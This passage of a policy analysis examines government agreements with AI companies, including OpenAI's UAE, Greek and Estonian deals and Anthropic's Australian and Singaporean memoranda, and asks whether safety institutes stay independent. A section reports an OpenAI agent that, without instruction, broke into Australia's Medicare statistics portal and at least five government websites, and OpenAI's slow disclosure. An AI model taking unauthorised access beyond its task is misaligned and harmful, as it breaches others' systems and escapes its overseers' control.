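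For a state that wants a data centre, coordination with the US government means needing its permission, because the leading AI chips come from American companies and Washington decides which countries may buy them. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters article published by The Straits Times, reports that the United Arab Emirates agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for NVIDIA chips and other American technology. OpenAI could hardly have obtained the promise about China by itself.

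For a state that only wants software, coordination with the US government mostly means sales support. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department backs the Chilean agreement through a programme that helps American AI companies win deals abroad. Chile needs no chip licence to train its civil servants, but Washington can also stop access to software, as its order against Anthropic's models showed.

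### Stargate UAE

The programme's first deal has two layers, an agreement between states and a commercial agreement beneath it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls the state agreement the "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership". It covers a planned campus in Abu Dhabi whose data centres could draw up to 5 gigawatts of electricity. The commercial agreement covers the first gigawatt, known as Stargate UAE. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* names the other parties as Oracle, NVIDIA, Cisco, the Japanese investor SoftBank and G42, an Emirati AI company. The commercial terms do not appear to be public.

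G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company. OpenAI is to be the first customer, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI seeks to increase global AI use in everyday life*, much as it would have been at Stargate UK.

Reuters put the cost of the first gigawatt at $30 billion. In its announcement, OpenAI also promised Emirati investment in Stargate's American sites, but gave no sum. It mentioned the UAE's earlier and much broader pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, was already a partner in Stargate, so some Emirati money would probably have gone into Stargate anyway.

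OpenAI also announced that the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". It is unclear what this means, because people in the UAE could already use ChatGPT. OpenAI did not promise them free subscriptions in the announcement.

Construction began in 2025, and the partners expected the first 200 megawatts, a fifth of the cluster, in 2026. TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* in June and EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* on 26 October both reported that the first phase was still expected to start operating before the end of the year. The companies do not appear to have announced an opening by early December.

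During Iran's war with the United States, Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans for the rest of the campus in response to the war, and four of them said it would probably spread the later phases across the country. Officials are also considering underground buildings and air defences. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned.

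Electricity is another constraint. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). The first 200 megawatts would equal only about 1% of that demand.

The UAE, a federation of hereditary monarchies, is an awkward partner for a programme meant to spread "democratic AI", which OpenAI defines as including "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control". Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models. OpenAI could defend the deal as a gain for American influence, since the UAE might otherwise have bought Chinese technology and the terms required it to cut those ties, but this doesn't show that the deal will make the UAE's use of AI any more democratic.

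In November 2026 Abu Dhabi signed four more agreements with OpenAI, covering areas such as permits, energy and investment. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) says Gulf funds were reportedly discussing at the time whether to join a $20–30 billion financing round for the company. If they join, the emirate's institutions could be OpenAI's landlord, customer and shareholder at once.

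### Greece

The Greek agreement is much closer to the British memoranda. Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis and several ministers signed it on 5 September 2025 with OpenAI and the Onassis Foundation, a Greek charity. OpenAI (2025) described a pilot of ChatGPT Edu, its chatbot for schools and universities, that would begin with teachers in selected upper secondary schools. The foundation would run the pilot day to day, and OpenAI would help design the training. A task force from the prime minister's office, the education ministry and the foundation would oversee the work.

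A second memorandum, due the next day, would set up a start-up accelerator with the development ministry and Endeavor Greece, which supports entrepreneurs. Participants would get OpenAI credits, technical advice and a visit to the company's San Francisco headquarters. OpenAI's announcement gives no budget for either scheme.

Vassilis Koutsoumpas, an adviser to Mitsotakis, said he wanted every child to benefit regardless of background (Global Government Forum, *Greek government strikes deal with Open AI to use tools for education*, 2025). A teacher pilot cannot show whether every child benefits. By May 2026 the accelerator had chosen 21 start-ups from 240 applications. OpenAI's progress report that month gave no figure for Greek teachers or schools.

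Greece's government later set binding safeguards on its own, when two ministries issued a joint decision on AI in secondary schools in May 2026. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of an OpenAI report on education, lists the decision's main rules. Schools take part voluntarily, trained teachers supervise, and a privacy assessment must come before any rollout. The decision bans fully automated grading and the profiling of students or teachers. These rules protect Greek students better than a memorandum could, because they don't depend on OpenAI's agreement.

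### Estonia

Estonia's deal with OpenAI predates OpenAI for Countries, which now includes it. In February 2025, OpenAI announced that it would bring ChatGPT Edu to the country's secondary schools through AI Leap (*TI-Hüpe* in Estonian), a national programme run by a public-private foundation. The pilot year had a budget of €4 million, half from the education ministry and half from private partners, according to Apolitical, a learning network for public servants. The budget works out to about €160 for each student and teacher covered.

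OpenAI advertised "cost-effective pricing" for ChatGPT Edu, so the foundation presumably pays for licences under a contract, though the price does not appear to be public. Eurydice, the EU's information network on education systems, reported that Estonia also negotiated with Anthropic. Teachers received premium accounts for Google's Gemini as well as ChatGPT.

Teachers got access in August 2025, but students had to wait because Estonian schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in lessons. Parliament changed the law in December, and students received their own application in late January 2026. OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu built it on ChatGPT, but it behaves differently. For example, a student who asks for an essay on Greek gods first gets questions about what the essay is for. Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for good tutoring, and the developers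 continuously test the application against them. OpenAI is not allowed to train its models on the students' conversations.

According to Apolitical, about 7,700 of the roughly 20,000 eligible students had activated accounts by March 2026. Just under half of those with accounts used the application each week, so fewer than one in five eligible students were weekly users. In May, however, OpenAI (2026) wrote that ChatGPT Edu "now reaches over 20,000 students" in Estonia. Use may have grown in two months, but 20,000 is about the size of the whole eligible group, so "reaches" probably means that students have access.

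Teachers adopted AI more readily. In a survey of 828 teachers at the end of the first year, 794 had used it at work, and those who estimated the time saved reported an average of 1.8 hours a week. Most used ChatGPT and a third also used Gemini, according to *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht. Teachers who like AI were probably more likely to answer, and the hours saved are respondents' own guesses.

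The student application did worse. Park reports an average rating of 3.07 out of 5 and a net promoter score of −27.5, meaning that people who would advise against it clearly outnumbered those who would recommend it. Only 182 people answered, but the result tempers the encouraging reaction in earlier tests with 900 students. The application may be unpopular partly because it makes students work harder, as it is meant to.

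Schools varied widely. Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026) describes 33 interviews with students and teachers at five schools, some of which struggled even to create accounts. AI Leap nevertheless expanded to vocational schools in autumn 2026. In *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative*, the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research had planned for this expansion to add 38,000 students and 2,000 teachers.

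### From eleven countries to Chile

By January 2026, eleven countries had signed up, and RTÉ noted that OpenAI had structured each deal differently. The company had passed its target of ten in less than a year, but it had originally described those ten as infrastructure projects, and several of the eleven countries were mainly buying or testing software.

Education has since become the largest visible part of the programme. On 21 January OpenAI (2026) launched Education for Countries, which offers ChatGPT Edu, training and joint research. The first group consisted of the governments of Estonia, Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, and the UAE, along with Italy's conference of university rectors. Singapore joined in May. Slovakia's education ministry expanded its cooperation in September, according to Teraz.sk's *Rezort školstva rozvíja spoluprácu s OpenAI v oblasti vzdelávania*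 (2026).

Malta agreed in May to give its citizens free access to ChatGPT Plus, a paid version of the chatbot. Peter Kyle and Sam Altman had once discussed something similar for Britain, but Global Government Forum, citing the Guardian, reported that the estimated cost of £2 billion ruled it out. The idea is far cheaper for Malta, which has about half a million people.

Chile's science ministry signed a memorandum with OpenAI in November. OpenAI was unusually candid about the memorandum's limits, writing that it "sets no investment or purchasing commitment". A joint team will decide the goals and the first work plan later.

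The table sorts the better-documented deals by legal form.

| Partner | Date | Form | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | July 2025 | Memorandum | Adoption, infrastructure, safety research |
| Greece | September 2025 | Two memoranda | Schools, start-ups |
| Singapore | May 2026 | Memorandum | Adoption, with more than S$300 million from OpenAI |
| Chile | November 2026 | Memorandum | Civil service training, start-ups |
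| UAE | May 2025 | Commercial agreement, under a framework between the two states | Data centre |
| Norway | July 2025 | Commercial project, with OpenAI as first customer | Data centre |
| Estonia | February 2025 | Probably a licence contract | Schools |
| Kazakhstan | By January 2026 | Probably a licence contract | Schools |
| Malta | May 2026 | Agreement of unclear form | ChatGPT Plus for citizens |
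| Abu Dhabi | November 2026 | Four agreements of unclear form | Energy, investment, public services |
| South Korea's water authority | January 2026 | Announcement of talks only | Warnings of floods and other water disasters |

An agreement's legal form is a poor predictor of its results. Greece's memoranda led to a working accelerator, while the British one led to no trials at DSIT in seven months. The form would still matter in a dispute, since Chile, for example, has no contract to enforce.

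### Do countries underuse AI?

In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026), who heads OpenAI for Countries, presents OpenAI's argument that most countries get far less from AI than they could. OpenAI uses "capability overhang" to mean the gap between what the tools can do and how people use them. The typical "power user" uses about seven times more of ChatGPT's advanced reasoning than the typical user. Among more than 70 countries with the highest ChatGPT usage, some use three times more advanced reasoning per person than others. These differences don't simply follow income, since Vietnam and Pakistan are among the heaviest users of agentic tools. Osborne concludes that countries that close the gap will pull ahead economically, and he offers OpenAI's programme as a way to do it.

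Part of this argument is convincing. Models have improved faster than most offices have learned to use them, and a government that leaves its staff to learn alone may lose years. The evidence about Vietnam and Pakistan also suggests that money isn't the only obstacle.

The measurements provide only weak support for the conclusion. They cover only ChatGPT, so a country whose programmers prefer Claude would seem to be falling behind. OpenAI defines a power user as someone at the 95th percentile, but the heaviest users of almost any product consume several times more than the typical one, so this gap doesn't show that typical users are underusing ChatGPT. Heavier use also doesn't necessarily bring greater benefit. Osborne writes that the differences "already translate into real productivity gains", but his essay gives no productivity figures.

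In schools, the problem looks more like overuse. Before AI Leap, between 64% and 90% of Estonian students used tools such as ChatGPT for schoolwork, often to get a quick answer. A 2026 survey of 5,000 students in ten European countries by the think tank ThinkYoung found that 79% had used AI for homework, but only 47% had received guidance on how to do so. Among students without guidance from teachers, 36% had AI do the assignment for them, compared with 18% of those who had guidance.

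Independent research also emphasises how students use AI over how much they use it. *Friend or foe?* (2026), from the European Commission's Directorate-General for Education, Youth, Sport and Culture, found that students learn more when they engage actively with generative AI and can learn less when they copy its output. The OECD's education director, Andreas Schleicher, reported that students who used chatbots for schoolwork scored about 20 points lower in science on average, though he warned that this did not prove cause. Governments therefore largely need guidance and teacher training, and they could meet much of that need without buying more ChatGPT.

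OpenAI seems to have moved somewhat towards this view. In November 2026, its *Closing the AI guidance gap in education* argued that teachers become more important as AI becomes more capable. The company still sells the product teachers would guide students to use.

### Who measures the results

OpenAI identifies the need, supplies the product meant to meet it, and helps measure whether it works. Each role is defensible on its own, since nobody else knows the product as well or has the usage data. Together, the roles give one company a great deal of influence over whether a government thinks its money was well spent.

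The most important study is a large randomised trial in Estonia, run by the University of Tartu with Stanford University and OpenAI. It combines students' chat logs with standardised tests, and tracks their motivation and persistence. This is a much better design than a satisfaction survey, and both universities have reputations to protect. But researchers at Tartu also helped build the application, so they, like OpenAI, have an interest in a favourable result.

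Another difficulty is that the rollout was national. Every upper secondary school got access from the start, so the researchers may have few students to compare who never had the application. They presumably compare different versions or ways of using it, which would show which one teaches best, but not whether students would have learned more without the application.

OpenAI has promised to share the findings publicly. Apolitical expected them in 2026, but the company's November report on education contained no measured learning outcomes. Public descriptions of the trial do not make clear whether OpenAI can comment on a draft or delay publication.

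Elsewhere OpenAI is more involved. Its May progress report said that deployments begin as research partnerships using the company's own "Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite". By designing the suite, OpenAI influences what counts as learning, even if the government's own researchers use it.

The same progress report listed "concrete signals of positive impact", nearly all of which concerned take-up or opinion:

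- In Jordan, over a million students and 100,000 teachers had "engaged" an AI assistant called Siraj.
- In Kazakhstan, over 84,000 educators had completed training, and 44,000 active educators had sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month. That is about one prompt a day each.
- In Slovakia, early surveys at universities found that educators believed they saved about five hours a week, nearly three times the Estonian estimate.

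Six months later, OpenAI itself rejected this kind of evidence. According to Park, its November report states that account activation, usage and satisfaction do not show that students are learning. The report advises governments to commission independent evaluations that the supplier cannot veto. This is good advice, and OpenAI could follow it by publishing its agreements with the Estonian researchers, including any right it has to review their results.

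Estonia has also commissioned a study of the risks. The University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics led it between January and June 2026, with a team that included researchers from a cryptography company and an official from the European Commission's AI Office. The AI Leap Foundation paid for the study, so it is not fully independent of the programme. Still, AI Leap published 12 risks on its website, several of them unflattering. They include weaker relationships between teachers and students, less reliable assessment and more work for teachers.

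In an interview with e-Estonia, some of the people behind AI Leap described offering the country as "a sort of testbed" for learning applications. A small country can reasonably agree to this if it learns as much from the test as the supplier does. OpenAI can use what it learns in Estonia to sell to other education ministries, but Estonia's benefit depends largely on results it does not yet have.

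### How sovereign is "sovereign AI"?

OpenAI introduced Stargate UAE as part of an effort to help governments "build sovereign AI capability in coordination with the U.S. government". A project that needs Washington's coordination falls short of the independence that campaigners for sovereign AI want. OpenAI uses "sovereign" more loosely, mostly for data and computers located inside a country.

Having a data center in the country gives the host government some benefits. The government can keep sensitive records within its borders, and it can protect and inspect the building. It may also gain bargaining power, because the company has expensive operations there that it could lose.

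OpenAI keeps control of its models. Its security paper states that no person or organisation will get access to them without OpenAI's direct approval. The company reviews the risks before each deployment of a new model and warns that some advanced models may be unsuitable for certain places. The UAE could therefore have to wait for a model that American customers already use, even if it has a $30 billion cluster.

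Once G42 has installed the chips, the US government cannot easily remove them, and they could in principle run another company's models if the contracts and export licences allow it. But chips age quickly, and the UAE would need American approval again to replace or add to them.

Dependence on a supplier for updates takes the longest to have an effect, as it does for Cohere's customers. Without updates, a model falls behind its rivals and nobody repairs newly discovered weaknesses. The Estonian risk study warns that an outside supplier could also raise its prices, suffer a failure that disrupts lessons, or provide an application whose values conflict with Estonia's. It adds that a domestic application might be worse and less secure. A country of 1.4 million people may sensibly decide not to pay for full sovereignty, which can be expensive.

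OpenAI's best answer to concerns about sovereignty is its open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Open weights and AI for all* announced that OpenAI would offer them to governments through the programme. A state that has downloaded such a model can run it on its own machines indefinitely, and neither OpenAI nor the US government can switch it off. This comes much closer to sovereignty than a data centre running closed models. However, OpenAI keeps its most capable models closed, and described the open ones as a way to build AI abroad "on US-led rails".

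The Decoder objected early on that OpenAI expected European countries to invest and provide a market while America led. This criticism fits the UAE better than Estonia. GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* presents AI Leap as an exercise of sovereignty, which is fair when it comes to how the schools use AI. Estonians decided how the application should teach, barred OpenAI from training on students' conversations and gave teachers a second supplier. They control none of the chips or models, but replacing ChatGPT in their schools would cost them far less than the UAE would lose if its main tenant left.

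A partner government could reduce its exposure to any withdrawal by asking for advance notice and a backup open-weight model that is already installed and tested. OpenAI's announcements for the UAE and Greece mention neither.

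## Anthropic with Australia and Singapore

Australia and Singapore each signed a memorandum with Anthropic in 2026. Both documents combine cooperation on AI safety with plans to spread the use of AI through government and business. Britain's memoranda do too, but Australia is the better case to examine because its government has released briefings and emails from the negotiations. The Australian government also had to deal with a serious incident involving OpenAI's software in 2026.

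### The Australian text

Dario Amodei and Tim Ayres, Australia's industry and science minister, signed the memorandum in Canberra on 1 April. Its purpose is to advance the National AI Plan, which the government released on 2 December 2025, and it repeats the plan's goals of capturing AI's opportunities, spreading the benefits and keeping Australians safe. Ayres and Charlton (2026), in *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic*, called it the first arrangement under the plan. The two sides had begun discussing it before the plan came out. In emails that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released under freedom of information law, one of Ayres's advisers recalled a mid-November chat about the memorandum and sent Anthropic a copy of the plan the day before its release.

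| Clause | Subject | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shared aims | Anthropic is committed to upholding Australia's laws and values |
| 2 | Safety | Technical exchanges with the AI Safety Institute and similar bodies; Anthropic will explore expanding in Australia and working with universities |
| 3 | Economy and energy | Use of Anthropic's Economic Index; talks on energy planning; Anthropic will follow the government's expectations for data centres |
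| 4 | Supply chains | Forecasts of the infrastructure that frontier AI will need in Australia and the region |
| 5 | Start-ups, skills and public service | Support for start-ups and training; access to Anthropic's infrastructure for local researchers; possible uses of AI in the public service |

The vague safety clause lists "technical exchanges and collaborations" without specifying who will do what, and it doesn't mention access to models, testing before release or the reporting of incidents. Anthropic promised much more in its own announcement. It said it would share its findings on new capabilities and risks and take part in joint evaluations, as it does with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan, which it described giving early access. The British government had used firmer words than its memorandum with OpenAI did. In Australia's case the firmer words came from the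 company, which is better for Australia, but the government would have only a press release to cite if Anthropic changed its mind.

The institute was also barely ready for joint evaluations. Almost two months later, the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), which describes an agreement with Britain, still referred to it as "currently being established".

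Anthropic's firmest promise is that it "will align" its Australian operations with government expectations for data centre developers, which ministers had published nine days before the signing. According to a briefing for ministers, also released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), officials had consulted Anthropic while writing the expectations, and on 12 March they agreed to send it a draft. Other developers may have had the same opportunity. The promise required little of Anthropic at the time because, according to the briefing, it was building its own data centres only in the United States.

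Officials also told ministers that Anthropic would extend to Australia its American pledge to pay its share of grid and generation costs. That pledge would be valuable to Australian households, but it isn't in the memorandum. Ayres's claim that the two sides were "securing investment into Australia's energy grid" also goes further than the text, in which Anthropic only welcomes opportunities to discuss energy planning.

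The Economic Index clause lists four sectors to study: natural resources, agriculture, healthcare and financial services. The Index tracks what people ask Claude to do, so it should show more about banks than about mines and farms, where much of the work happens away from a computer.

On the day of the signing, Anthropic announced A$3 million in Claude credits for research at four institutions. The Australian National University will use Claude to analyse genetic data on rare diseases and will build it into computing courses. The Murdoch Children's Research Institute will use it to look for treatments for childhood heart disease. These projects are worthwhile, and they also teach researchers and students to use Anthropic's product.

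The clause on the public service came from the government. On 6 February an adviser to Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for the digital economy, told Anthropic that the government had accepted the company's changes to the draft with "only two minor exceptions". She added that officials were testing an extra clause on work with the public service. The released emails do not include Anthropic's changes, so outsiders can't judge how much they mattered.

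### Terms the Australian text leaves out

The memorandum has no end date or review date, and no terms on confidentiality, personal data or conflicts of interest. It rules out preferential treatment for Anthropic and leaves the government free to deal with other companies. The government later made a similar agreement with Microsoft. In *New agreement on AI collaboration with Microsoft*, Ayres and Charlton welcomed a A$25 billion investment by that company on the same day. Anthropic's memorandum contains no investment figure.

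The confidentiality terms may be in a separate document. On 13 March a senior official, Simon Writer, circulated an updated memorandum with a "Confidentiality Deed", apparently to Anthropic, whose staff had met officials the day before. Unlike the memorandum, a deed is enforceable. No public record shows whether anyone signed the deed or what information it covers. If it covers test results, it could affect what Australians learn about Anthropic's models more than anything in the published text.

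There may be further agreements. The briefing compares the memorandum to a "head agreement", a general document under which the parties negotiate detailed ones, and suggests that these could cover AI safety and public service use. None appears to be public so far.

### The Singaporean memorandum

Singapore and Anthropic signed a memorandum on 14 October 2026, but neither appears to have published the full text. Its contents are known only from what the two sides told reporters, so outsiders cannot check whether it includes a procurement clause, an end date or a statement that it is not legally binding.

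Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, signed the memorandum with Chng Kai Fong, the most senior official at Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI. *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two sides plan technical exchanges on model evaluation, testing standards and incident response. Anthropic will also offer Economic Index data and help with skills. The rest of the memorandum concerns research on adoption and the responsible use of AI by businesses and public bodies.

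Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the region, said Singapore gets no priority access to models before their commercial release (Young and Yeo, 2026, *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*). Evaluators can therefore help Anthropic understand a model that is already on sale, or advise on methods, but the memorandum gives them no right to test a model before its release. Singapore's position seems weaker than that of the three countries where Anthropic described early access.

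Anthropic has worked with Singaporean institutions since 2023, before the memorandum was signed, including on a project that tested its models for harmful outputs in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil. The project shows what a small country can contribute, since an American company is less likely to notice when a safeguard fails in Tamil. In the week of the signing, Anthropic also held a session with Singapore's AI Safety Institute to train officials and civil society experts to evaluate models. The training is useful, but it means some of Singapore's evaluators are learning the job from a company whose models they may evaluate.

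Koh (2026), in *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore on AI safety*, reported that more than 1,500 officers at GovTech, the government's technology agency, were already using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build and maintain digital services. GIC, the sovereign wealth fund, first invested in Anthropic in September 2025 and led a US$30 billion funding round in February 2026. Singapore is therefore a customer and part-owner of a company whose models it tests. A damaging evaluation of Claude could cost the Singaporean state money, although GIC makes its own investment decisions and nothing suggests that it has influenced any testing.

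### Should one agreement cover both?

Governments can deal with safety separately from adoption. Earlier in the year, Singapore's MDDI signed a memorandum with OpenAI on applied AI, talent and wider access to the technology. *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate memorandum with Microsoft in June dealt with safety and security. Australia's agreement with Britain covers only safety and security.

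One practical reason to combine model testing and government adoption is that few officials in any government understand frontier models well, and a small country can't easily staff two separate teams. Testers can advise departments on how to use a model, and departments that use it every day will notice failures that laboratory tests missed. If testers find a serious weakness, they already know which agencies to warn.

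Bargaining power is another reason. Anthropic has little commercial need to send engineers to Canberra or Singapore to discuss evaluation methods, but it wants customers there. A government that offers help with adoption may get more attention to safety in return. Mann also argued that companies need the help, because when Anthropic trains a new model "nobody really knows what exactly the capabilities are".

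The objection is that the body judging the product also helps to spread it. This can cause trouble even if nobody acts dishonestly. Officials who have promised ministers investment, and whose colleagues are introducing Claude across the public service, will hope that an evaluation goes well. If the result is bad, they may accept the company's explanation too quickly, or delay publishing the result until after an announcement.

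Australia's documents partly support this objection. The briefing lists the AI Safety Institute within the industry department, next to the National AI Centre, which promotes business use of AI. Under the heading "What we want", officials listed Anthropic's investment and operations in Australia first, recognising the signing second, and managing AI's effects on the economy and society third.

The two subjects also overlapped in the negotiations. In February, Charlton's adviser wrote to Anthropic that the coming weeks would include meetings on the Safety Institute's role and "engagement model", and on barriers to investment. Anthropic was discussing how the institute would work with developers while the government was seeking its investment. Consulting developers on this is reasonable, since the institute depends on their cooperation, but it would look more independent if it had first published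 standard terms for testing and offered them to every developer.

The United States separated the two functions for nuclear power in 1974, when Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated it, and divided its work between two agencies. Critics had complained for years that promotion was weakening safety. The comparison is limited because the Commission could refuse a licence, whereas neither the Australian nor the Singaporean institute can stop Anthropic from releasing a model. That makes a conflict of interest less dangerous in one respect, but it still matters because an institute that can only offer opinions depends almost entirely on its credibility.

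Singapore's institute is publicly funded but has somewhat more distance from its government because it is based at Nanyang Technological University. For both countries, much depends on whether evaluators can publish an unwelcome result without the company's consent. Constantin cites a Reuters report, published the day before the Singapore signing, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought control over what outside reviewers publish. The Australian memorandum does not address this, and the Singaporean terms are unknown.

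Separate documents would not solve the problem if the same officials negotiated both. But they would let a government end or suspend adoption work without losing its safety contacts. They would also let a safety institute sign its own agreement, as Britain's AISI did with Google DeepMind. On balance, the arguments for combining the two are arguments for cooperation between testers and users, which governments can arrange internally without negotiating both subjects with the company at once.

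### The OpenAI intrusion

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government body, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers the scheme.

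The harm appears to have been small. The portal held aggregate figures, and the government said the agent had accessed no personal information. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, described the material as "not particularly sensitive". Ministers were worried because nobody had told the agent to break in.

OpenAI was slow to tell the Australian government. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company did not email Services Australia until 10 September, twelve weeks after the intrusion. The email went to an address for tips from the public, and staff noticed it the following afternoon. The government was responsible for some of the delay, since the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute did not learn of the incident until nine days after the email.

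Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September after phoning Sam Altman. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that how it gave notice was unacceptable, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The government closed the portal, moved the data to more secure systems and ordered a rapid review. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reported that by the next day the government was considering new laws from 2027, which could include mandatory breach reporting and closer oversight of data centres.

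Anthropic and OpenAI did not attend a Senate hearing on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* (2026). Both appeared before a joint committee five days later, although OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, instead of Altman. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Kwon called the company's response "not good enough". OpenAI had by then confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites. Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach if OpenAI had not reported it.

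### What the law allowed

Australia could investigate OpenAI without a partnership with it. The federal Criminal Code makes unauthorised access to restricted data an offence, and a company can commit it. Proving fault is difficult because prosecutors must show that the accused intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. For a company, that could mean showing that it authorised or tolerated the conduct. OpenAI said the intrusion was unintentional, and Marles had already told reporters that the agent "wasn't asked to" do it, which would help the defence. No charges appear to have followed by early December.

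OpenAI does not seem to have had any legal duty to tell the government what its agent had done. Australia's privacy law requires organisations to report serious breaches of personal information that they hold. It is aimed at the organisation that loses data, not at a company whose software takes it, and this case involved no personal information.

The rapid review addressed both gaps. On 10 November Albanese published its 18 recommendations and said the government accepted them all. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the recommendations include options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Australia already has such an offence for foreign bribery, which makes a company liable for bribery by its associates unless it had adequate procedures to prevent it. A similar rule for AI would make a court ask what precautions the developer took,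 which is a much better question when an agent acts on its own.

The review recommended that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reports of AI safety incidents, so accepting the recommendation in full commits ministers only to considering them. Ministers' other plans go further, and include a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Ten days later, EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reported that the regulator was still only a plan.

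The review also had an independence problem, since it examined some of the agencies that ran it. The prime minister's department ran it with several other bodies, including Services Australia, which had overlooked OpenAI's email for a day and a half, and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. Albanese had said the review would examine why the security agencies had not detected the breach. The government released the recommendations but not the findings, so the public can't tell how frankly these agencies assessed themselves.

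### A partial test of independence

The response suggests that a government seeking AI investment may still confront AI companies. While Australia was trying to attract data centres, its prime minister publicly rebuked one of their largest potential customers, raised the possibility of criminal charges and announced a regulator.

The incident is only a partial test, because OpenAI does not appear to have had a memorandum with the Australian government. Ministers were also confronting the company over an intrusion into their own systems that voters knew about. A similar incident involving Anthropic, or one that ministers could keep private, would be a harder test.

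Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the joint committee that the company had looked for cases of its models accessing Australian government systems without authorisation and found none. That may well be right, but Australia has no obvious way to check. The memorandum provides for technical exchanges but gives the government no right to inspect Anthropic's logs.

The planned laws should be a better guide. A regulator and a reporting duty would apply to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI, and the government announced the regulator seven months after signing with Anthropic. The memorandum evidently did not prevent this and does not seem to have prompted it. On the day of the signing, the independent MP Kate Chaney welcomed the agreement in *MOU signals positive intent but Australians deserve stronger action* (2026), but accused the government of a "hands-off approach" to AI. The Medicare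 breach changed that approach. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have said they would welcome mandatory reporting, so ministers have not yet had to adopt a rule that their partner opposes.

The incident is also the best argument for having some kind of safety agreement. OpenAI sent a warning about a breach of government systems to an inbox for public tips. Regular exchanges between a developer and a safety institute would at least give the developer a person to call. Singapore's memorandum covers incident response, unlike the Australian one, which was signed before the breach. But when reporters asked how soon Anthropic would share news of an incident, Sellitto answered "as quickly as we responsibly can". Kwon had similarly explained OpenAI's long silence by saying that the company wanted to understand more of the facts first. A legal deadline would take the decision about timing away from the company.

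Legal powers don't guarantee cooperation either. The European Union's AI Office can demand documents from developers and request access to their models, but Constantin reports that it has struggled to get what it asked for, including for Anthropic's Mythos. Australia will face the same difficulty if its regulator depends on foreign companies for evidence. It will also have to decide where to put the regulator, and putting it in the industry department, alongside the officials who negotiate for investment, would create the same conflict that the memorandum raises for the Safety Institute.

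## Agreements in the United States

The United States signed memoranda with frontier AI companies six months before Britain did, but the US memoranda were much narrower. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a new body inside the federal standards agency NIST, signed one each with OpenAI and Anthropic. Both covered testing and research, but not public services or investment. By mid-2026 five companies had testing agreements. The government had also begun reviewing new models under rules it would not publish, and had briefly barred foreigners from using Anthropic's best models.

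### The testing agreements

Under the 2024 memoranda, the U.S. AI Safety Institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

The memoranda also gave opponents of California's SB 1047 a federal alternative to point to. The bill, which the state legislature had just passed, would have imposed safety duties on frontier developers and, unlike the voluntary memoranda, carried penalties. Sam Altman posted about OpenAI's agreement, saying it was important for this to happen "at the national level". TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* took this as an indirect criticism of the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the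 bill a month later, though the memoranda probably didn't decide that.

In September 2025, NIST (2025) reported that both companies had made security improvements as a result of the testing. According to OpenAI, the testing found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that operates a computer for the user. A skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day after they were reported.

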